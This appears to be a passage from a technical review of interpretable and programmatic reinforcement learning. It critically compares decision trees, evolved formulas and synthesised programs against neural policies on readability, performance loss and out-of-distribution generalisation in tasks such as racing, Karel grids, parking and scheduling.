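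In two recent studies, *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (Qian and Zhao, 2025) and *ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026), researchers copied neural networks for Atari games into readable models such as decision trees. They then gave participants states from a game and asked them to infer the agent's action from the readable model.

The 2025 paper prints a tree for Ms. Pac-Man, and one path through it looks like this:

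```
Feature_12 <= 14173.283  ->  yes
Feature_4  <= 2304.729   ->  yes
Feature_2  <= 6694.608   ->  yes: action 7
```

Anyone who has the three values can follow this path in a few seconds. But the features are unnamed numbers that a neural network computes from the screen, so the reader can't tell what is happening in the game when the agent chooses action 7. Qian and Zhao claim that their method substantially improves people's understanding of the agent, but correct answers on this task would mainly show that participants can compare numbers.

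Qian and Zhao fitted this kind of tree to only 36 states, one for each pair of the game's nine actions. A participant could follow the tree perfectly and still be wrong about the network's action, because the tree is a poor copy of the network. The 2026 method uses all the states from 1,000 recorded episodes, which should reduce this problem.

Prediction scores also need a baseline. One of the Ms. Pac-Man networks in the 2026 study took the same action throughout its recorded episodes, so a reader could predict its actions perfectly without knowing anything about ghosts or pellets.

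In both studies, participants also watch clips of the original agent and the readable one and rate how much they trust each. Tambwekar and colleagues' result with the two videos is a reason for caution about these ratings.

Other researchers do not test their programs on people. In *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning*, Ringer and Tokio (2026) argue that extracted trees often remain too large for people to understand reliably. They remove parts of a tree, keeping each change only if the policy still performs about as well, and use proxies to track interpretability. Kohler and colleagues (2025) used a program's running time and memory as such proxies. Without more human results for comparison, it is hard to say how well any of these proxies predict what a reader will understand.

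None of these studies gave people an evolved formula such as −cos(cos(y)) and asked where the agent would end up. In SimpleGoal, a participant with a calculator could work out each action of Deproost and colleagues' second program correctly and still not notice that the agent crashes when it starts from (0.9, 0.9). To find the crash, the participant would have to choose that starting point and work through five steps of arithmetic.

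The studies also leave out the readers these programs are often intended for, such as the engineers responsible for industrial controllers. A control engineer would recognise a PID controller at once and would know which engine speeds are dangerous, so the results for online volunteers may underestimate what engineers can do. However, expertise helped only a little in Siu and colleagues' study.

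## How much performance does a readable policy give up, and does it generalise better?

A program policy often performs worse than a neural network, but the gap varies widely. The racing program that Verma and colleagues found took 13% longer per lap than its network on the easier of two tracks and 45% longer on the harder one. Deproost and colleagues' evolved formulas came close to a network's return on SimpleGoal, while Guo and colleagues' lunar lander program had a lower average return than a network. These studies used different tasks and search methods, so they don't show what causes the loss in performance.

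### Forty thousand small policies

Kohler and colleagues made a much broader comparison in 2025. They took trained networks from a public collection, covering eight classic control problems, four simulated robots and four Atari games. They distilled each network into 15 kinds of small policy: a linear policy, ordinary and oblique trees in five sizes each, and very small neural networks in four sizes. Repeated runs brought the total to about 40,000 policies. The harder tasks are less well covered, with 35,000 of the policies for classic control and only 400 for Atari.

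To compare such different policies, the researchers rewrote each one as plain Python with every operation written out. They measured how long each program takes to choose an action and how many bytes it occupies. Time is a proxy for the effort of following one decision, and size for the effort of reading the whole policy, which are Lipton's two senses of simulatability.

The rewriting matters because software libraries obscure how much computation a policy does. Before the rewriting, policies of the same kind scored almost the same even when one had many times more parameters than another. Afterwards, trees scored better than networks on time, but a network could score better than a tree on size, which fits Lipton's warning about deep trees.

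Both measures are rough, because multiplying by 30.830 is about as easy for a processor as comparing two numbers, but harder for a person. The method also can't yet handle programs with loops, because the number of written-out steps would change with the state.

The small policies almost always matched the networks they imitated on classic control tasks, but fell short on average on the robot tasks and Atari games. No kind of policy was best everywhere. A small network offered the best trade-off between reward and readability on the lunar lander, and a tree did on Pong. On the submarine game Seaquest, none of the policies reached the target of 2,000 points, which was the lower of the network's score and a human's.

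Simpler policies sometimes did better. On the lunar lander, simplifying the policy up to a point did not reduce reward, and on Pong only the simpler policies reached the target. Kohler and colleagues suggest that simplicity can prevent a policy from fitting accidental patterns in its training data. But the network they copied also reaches the Pong target and is far more complex than any of the copies, so complexity alone can't explain why the larger copies fell short. The fitting method, which used a library's default settings, may have fitted them poorly.

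Some of the loss occurs because the search stops too early, and a person may be able to recover it by editing the program. Trivedi and colleagues asked people with a basic understanding of programming to improve programs for three Karel tasks. Three edits raised the reward by 97% on average, and five raised it by 125%. The starting programs must have been worse than the search usually produced, because its average returns on these tasks were 0.81, 0.45 and 0.45 out of 1, and perfect edits to programs of that quality would have raised the reward by only 89% on average.

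### Why the number of inputs matters

Kohler and colleagues also asked which features of a task predict how readable its best policies are. They trained a statistical model to predict the time and size scores from seven features, such as episode length and the network's reward. The number of inputs was the most useful feature for predicting both scores, with 81% of the total importance for time and 36% for size.

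A linear policy, the simplest formula in the study, needs one weight for every combination of an input and an action, plus a constant for each action. Mountain car has two inputs and three actions, so its linear policy has nine numbers. Seaquest has 180 inputs and 18 actions, so its linear policy has 3,258 numbers, which makes it unreadable.

Trees avoid this problem because each test reads only one input, but they have to repeat tests for each object. Many of Seaquest's inputs are the coordinates of objects such as sharks and divers, and a tree can't express "move away from the nearest shark" once for all sharks. A language with a loop over objects could state the rule in a line or two, but Kohler and colleagues did not test such a language.

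They take their result as support for an earlier argument that finding readable policies for tasks with many inputs is computationally hard, as program synthesis is in general. The experiment can't establish that, because the failure on Seaquest could come from a representation gap or a poor fit. With only 16 tasks, it is also hard to separate the effect of the number of inputs from other differences between an Atari game and a pole-balancing problem.

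### How long does a good program have to be?

For some navigation tasks, a program of limited length can be optimal. *There is no Accuracy-Interpretability Tradeoff in Reinforcement Learning for Mazes* (Mansour, Moshkovitz and Rudin, 2022) proves this for mazes with rectangular obstacles where every step carries the same penalty. Such a maze always has an optimal policy in the form of an oblique decision tree, whose depth grows at most in proportion to log k + 2^d, where k is the number of obstacles and d is the number of dimensions.

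In a flat maze, their construction works as follows:

1. Extend every side of every obstacle into a line across the whole maze, and draw two more lines through the goal. The lines cut the maze into rectangular cells.
2. Compute the shortest route to the goal from every point where two lines cross.
3. Use the tree's first tests to find the cell that contains the agent, halving the remaining possibilities each time.
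4. For each of the cell's four corners, add the agent's distance to the corner and the corner's distance to the goal. Go to the corner with the smallest total.

With 100 obstacles, there are up to 201 lines in each direction. Eight tests locate the agent horizontally and eight vertically, and three more comparisons pick the best corner. Each decision therefore takes about 19 tests, and doubling the number of obstacles adds only about two.

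Following one decision is easy, but nobody could read the entire tree, because the lines create about 40,000 cells and the construction gives each its own branch. Kohler and colleagues similarly ask how Mansour and colleagues can know that such trees are interpretable. The claim in the Mansour paper's title holds only if interpretability is measured by the tree's depth.

The formula includes 2^d because a cell in d dimensions has 2^d corners, and the tree has to compare them all. A cell has four corners in two dimensions, eight in three and 1,024 in ten. The formula gives an upper limit, so shorter trees may exist, but the proof guarantees little for tasks with many inputs.

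Shabadi, Fijalkow and Matricon (2024), in *Programmatic Reinforcement Learning*, proved a similar result for programs with loops. Their world is a square divided into regions, each allowing movement only in certain directions. The agent must get from a fixed starting point to a target region in as few moves as possible. In one of their examples, the shortest path crosses the same triangle twice, first to the right and later to the left, so a rule that gives each region a single action can't produce it.

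Their language therefore gives the agent a sequence of subgoals. Each part of a program specifies which edge the agent should head for from its current edge, and repeats these instructions until the agent reaches the next subgoal. The idea comes from a mechanical mouse that Claude Shannon built in 1950. After the mouse explored a maze, its circuits stored only the places where it had to change direction.

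Shabadi and colleagues prove that an optimal program needs at most on the order of n⁴ instructions, where n is the number of regions. A program needs at most n² subgoals, and the m-th subgoal needs at most 12m instructions. For five regions, the limit is 12 × (1 + 2 + … + 25) = 3,900 instructions. Programs can be far shorter than this. Their program for a five-region spiral has a single loop with instructions for four edges.

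The loop is also why the limit doesn't depend on the length of the path. If the agent has to circle the target 50 times, the program can repeat the same four instructions. But the proof counts every coordinate in the program as one unit of length, however many digits it has. Shabadi and colleagues acknowledge that this is unrealistic and give a separate limit for the digits.

Both proofs assume that the programmer has an exact map, and both concern optimal policies. Someone who wants a readable policy would usually accept a slightly longer route for a much shorter program. Shabadi and colleagues list this trade-off as an open question.

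### Three scheduling rules and a depth limit

*Scheduling That Speaks*, from May 2026, addresses the trade-off directly, with a formula for how much return a program loses at a given depth. The task is to schedule jobs on machines so that the last job finishes as early as possible. At each step, the program chooses one of five standard rules for picking the next operation, based on five summary numbers. One of the resulting programs, with the names of the rules written out, is:

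```
if 1.00 + 0.79*LD - 0.84*AM + 1.20*AO - 0.84*JD - 1.84*ST > 0:
    most work remaining first
elif -1.11 - 0.24*LD + 1.66*AM + 1.35*AO - 1.98*JD + 1.46*ST > 0:
    least operations remaining first
else:
    shortest processing time first
```

`AM` is the share of machines available, `AO` is the share of operations available, and the other three numbers measure how evenly the remaining work is spread. A factory planner would recognise the three rules at once, but the conditions are harder to interpret because each adds up five different quantities.

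The researchers prove that the best program of depth d satisfies:

loss of return ≤ (L_V + L_Q) / (1 − γ) × c^d

L_V and L_Q measure how sharply the optimal returns can change between similar states. The constant c, which is below 1, limits the share of states that can remain on either side of a test. If c is 0.5, each extra level halves the limit, so four levels reduce it to a sixteenth.

This is too optimistic for a task with five inputs. The proof requires every test to shrink the diameter of the region it divides, meaning the distance between the region's two most different states. If all five inputs range from 0 to 1, the diameter starts at √5, or about 2.24. A cut through the middle halves the region along only one input, so four cuts, each along a different input, reduce the diameter to 1.41 rather than to 0.14, a sixteenth of its starting value.

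With n inputs, it takes n cuts of this kind to halve the diameter once. For Seaquest's 180 inputs, that would mean a program 180 levels deep. A program can be much shorter if most inputs rarely affect the best action, but the formula doesn't account for this.

In the experiments, the researchers capped program depth at 4 because large programs are hard to understand. They took that limit from *Reclaiming the Source of Programmatic Policies*, which is about Karel programs, so nothing suggests that it is right for schedulers or factory planners.

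The next table shows how much longer each method's schedules were than the best known ones, for three problem sizes. The "network choosing rules" selects from the same five rules as the program. The "neural scheduler" generates complete schedules, and the solver is conventional optimisation software given an hour per problem.

| Jobs × machines | Best single rule | Network choosing rules | Program | Neural scheduler | Solver |
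|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 × 15 | 17.7% | 17.0% | 9.1% | 6.5% | 0.02% |
| 30 × 20 | 23.4% | 20.8% | 14.9% | 12.7% | 2.8% |
| 100 × 20 | 7.7% | 7.1% | 1.0% | 2.1% | 3.9% |

The program beat the network that chooses rules in all 16 groups of problems. The researchers attribute this to the network being rewarded only when the schedule is complete, which makes it hard to learn the value of each step. The program search doesn't need these values because it only compares finished schedules. However, the neural scheduler beat the program in 12 of the 16 groups, so restricting the policy to five rules and a shallow program probably hurts performance, at least on smaller problems.

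The researchers trained a separate program for each problem, with up to 10,000 attempts at that problem. The results therefore show how well the search can optimise a known problem, but not whether the resulting program would work on jobs it wasn't trained on.

### The case that programs generalise better

Many researchers expect a program to make up for its lower return by generalising better to new situations. Out-of-distribution tests check this by running a policy in situations that differ from those in training. Much of the early evidence came from car racing, Karel and parking tasks.

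Verma and colleagues trained a network and a program on each of two tracks, then tested each pair on two new tracks of similar difficulty. The networks crashed on all four new tracks, after 1.6 to 3.2 kilometres, while the programs completed them all.

They also made the sensors for engine speed and the car's position on the track unreliable. This should have been a hard test for the program, because its acceleration depends on exactly these two sensors. When the sensors failed half the time, the network drove 21 metres on the easier track before crashing, while the program drove nearly two kilometres.

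Trivedi and colleagues trained on Karel grids of 8 × 8 or 12 × 12 cells and tested on grids of 100 × 100. On two tasks, climbing stairs and escaping a maze, the programs from their system LEAPS kept a perfect score of 1. A network with memory, given the same sensor readings as the programs, scored 0 on the stairs and 0.04 on the maze. VIPER's decision trees scored 0 and 0.10.

A network that received the whole grid scored 0 on both, but this doesn't measure generalisation. Such a network can't accept a larger grid than the one it was built for, so Trivedi and colleagues trained a new one on the large grids, and it failed to learn the tasks.

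The programs did not always generalise either. On the task of adding a marker wherever one already lies, LEAPS's score fell from 0.81 on the small grid to 0.21 on the large one. On the harvesting task it fell from 0.45 to 0.

### A more cautious driver

Rajabpour and colleagues re-examined all three tasks in 2025. They suspected that the racing program had coped with new tracks because it drove more slowly, so they trained networks with a reward that encourages caution. The reward at each moment is:

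β·V·cos θ − |V·sin θ| − V·|d|

V is the car's speed, θ the angle between the car and the track, and d the distance from the centre line. The original reward has β = 1 and the cautious one has β = 0.5. If the car points straight ahead at a distance of 0.6 from the centre line, the original reward is V − 0.6V = 0.4V, so driving faster increases it. The cautious reward is 0.5V − 0.6V = −0.1V, so driving faster lowers it until the car gets closer to the centre line.

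The table gives lap times, and its last column shows how many of the cautious networks completed each track. Only networks that had learned the training track were tested on the new ones.

| Track | Program | Original network | Cautious network | Cautious networks that finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easier track (training) | 1:02 | 0:54 | 1:17 | 13 of 30 |
| G-Track-2 (new) | 1:41 | crashed | 1:48 | 10 of 13 |
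| E-Road (new) | 1:52 | crashed | 1:54 | 9 of 13 |
| Harder track (training) | 2:39 | 1:50 | 2:24 | 4 of 15 |
| Alpine 2 (new) | 3:17 | crashed | 3:13 | 4 of 4 |
| Ruudskogen (new) | 3:20 | crashed | 2:46 | 4 of 4 |

Neural policies can generalise in this task, since between 69% and 100% of the networks that had learned their training track could also drive on the new tracks. On the harder track and the two new tracks paired with it, the cautious networks were faster than the program.

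But most cautious networks never learned the training track. Of the 30 trained on the easier track, only nine or ten completed either new track. An engineer can discard the failures before deployment, so it is reasonable to leave them out of the comparison, but getting one network that drives well still requires training many.

Speed also doesn't fully explain the program's success on new tracks. On the easier track, the program was only about seven seconds slower than the network that crashed elsewhere, and 15 seconds faster than the cautious networks. Yet all three of its runs succeeded on the new tracks, while about a quarter of the cautious networks failed. This could still be luck, because if each run had a 75% chance of success, all three would succeed 42% of the time. In Verma's later work with 25 runs per track, programs found by the same method crashed often, even on their training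 tracks.

Another weakness of the comparison is that Rajabpour and colleagues trained only the cautious networks themselves and took the results for the original reward from the 2018 paper. Any other difference between the two training set-ups could have contributed to the improvement. They did not repeat the test with unreliable sensors, so the program's advantage there still stands.

### The same few inputs on every grid

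For Karel, Rajabpour and colleagues gave a network the same local sensors as the programs. They replaced the earlier network's learned memory with a simpler form of memory, the agent's last action as an extra input. The agent needs some memory because its sensors can give identical readings going up the stairs and coming down, and the last action can help it tell the two apart.

| Task | LEAPS, small grid | LEAPS, 100 × 100 | Network, small grid | Network, 100 × 100 |
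|---|---|---|---|---|
| Climb stairs | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Find the way through a maze | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Add markers to existing ones | 0.81 | 0.21 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Collect a marker in each corner | 0.45 | 0.45 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Harvest a full grid | 0.45 | 0.00 | 0.59 | 0.04 |

The network matched or beat LEAPS on every task, at both grid sizes. Grid size hardly matters on the first four tasks, partly because the network can receive only 80 different inputs after its first step. The sensors report whether the cells in front, to the left and to the right are clear and whether there is a marker, which gives 16 possible readings, and the network also receives its last action, which is one of five. These 80 inputs are the same on a grid of any size, so the large grid gives the network almost nothing new to process.

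This also means a reader could print the network's whole policy as an 80-row table. The weights would remain unreadable, but the table would show what the agent does in any given situation.

Harvesting shows the limits of such a small memory. An agent that sweeps the grid row by row has to turn left at the end of one row and right at the end of the next, and it can't infer which turn is due from its last action. The large test was also impossible to complete, because collecting a marker and moving on takes two actions, the grid has roughly 10,000 markers, and the researchers ended each episode after 10,000 steps. A policy could still have scored about half within that limit, but neither came close.

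The comparison refutes the claim that a neural policy can't generalise to larger Karel grids, but it does not show that networks are better than programs at Karel. LEAPS was an early search method, and simple hill climbing on program text later solved all of LEAPS's original tasks. Rajabpour and colleagues also chose their network's settings from up to 216 combinations and, where they could, trained it on every possible placement of the agent and the goal.

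### Parking remains difficult for both

The third task is the parking problem from the earlier state-machine example. In training, the gap between the two parked cars is 12 to 13.5 units long, and in the test it is 11 to 12. Inala and colleagues introduced this task in 2020 as evidence that state machines generalise well.

Rajabpour and colleagues trained 30 state machines and 15 networks and tested each on 100 starting positions. Two state machines solved all 100 positions in both training and testing. Six networks solved all the training positions, but none solved all the test positions. The best state machines therefore generalised better than the best networks, but most state machines did poorly even in training. On average, the state machines solved 26% of the training positions and 16% of the test positions, while the networks solved 86% and 18%.

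Which kind of policy is better depends on whether the user can test candidates before choosing one. A manufacturer who could test them all on narrow gaps would keep one of the two perfect state machines. Someone who had to pick a policy at random would do about equally badly with either kind. The small drop for state machines, from 26% to 16%, is also weak evidence that they generalise, because a policy that already fails in training can't do much worse.

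Parking doesn't require a state machine either. Rajabpour and colleagues point out that a decision tree could solve the task if its inputs included the last action. If the car had just been reversing, the tree would keep it reversing until the gap behind it got too small, and then switch to going forward. The researchers could not find a neural policy that did this reliably.

### What did the work?

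Rajabpour and colleagues conclude that fewer inputs and less aggressive behaviour account for much of the apparent advantage of programs. A network with many inputs can learn accidental correlations. For example, if the exit of every small training maze is near the lower edge, a network that receives the whole grid may learn to head down. A policy with only local sensors can't learn this, but it can learn to follow the wall on its right, which works in mazes of any size. A program's language usually limits its inputs in this way, but an engineer can limit a network's inputs too.

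Rajabpour and colleagues attribute the racing results to programs being harder to optimise. The network learned to take its training track as fast as possible, which left no margin for sharper bends. The search for programs never found one that fast. They suspect that faster programs would also fail on new tracks. They did not test this, although the cautious networks make it plausible.

If this is right, the racing program's lower return and better generalisation have the same cause, and an engineer could get both from a network by changing the reward. But the engineer would have to know in advance that caution will be needed. The restricted language had a similar effect without anyone planning for sharper bends.

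### A maze that requires a plan

Rajabpour and colleagues argue that a better test would use tasks where a policy needs a data structure that networks struggle to learn, such as a stack or a queue. They propose SparseMaze, a maze with corridors two cells wide. Following a wall in this maze may not lead to the goal, so an agent that senses only nearby cells has to remember where it has been.

A neural policy with a learned memory, trained on 20 × 20 mazes, reached the goal in 9% of tests at that size and 11% of tests on 100 × 100 mazes. After 21 rounds of FunSearch, its language model had produced a Python program that solved every test maze at both sizes.

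The program uses breadth-first search, a standard algorithm. It keeps a queue of cells to explore, starting with the agent's own. It repeatedly takes the oldest cell from the queue and adds that cell's unexplored neighbours to the end, together with the path to each. Because it explores nearer cells first, the first path that reaches the goal is one of the shortest. A reader can tell from the text that this works on a maze of any size. A reader can also find a harmless mistake in the line `set((r, c))`, which stores the starting row and column as two separate numbers instead of one position, so the program may explore the starting cell twice.

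Rajabpour and colleagues present this as a proof of concept, based on a single run of FunSearch. They also note that breadth-first search assumes the agent can jump between distant cells, since consecutive entries in the queue may be far apart in the maze. Depth-first search, which follows one corridor and then backs up, would better suit an agent that has to walk.

The printed program avoids the problem by working out the whole path before it moves, instead of exploring the maze by walking. It reads the positions of all the walls and the goal, and the instructions to the language model explained how to get this information. But Rajabpour and colleagues describe the task as one for an agent that senses only the cells around it. If the network had only those local sensors, the comparison has the same flaw they found in earlier work, except that the program now has the advantage in inputs.

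The network also did no worse on the large mazes than on the small ones, so it failed to learn the task at all rather than failing to generalise. The agent earns a reward only at the goal, so a network that starts with random moves rarely gets any feedback. The language model had almost certainly seen breadth-first search many times in its training data and needed only to recognise that it applied.
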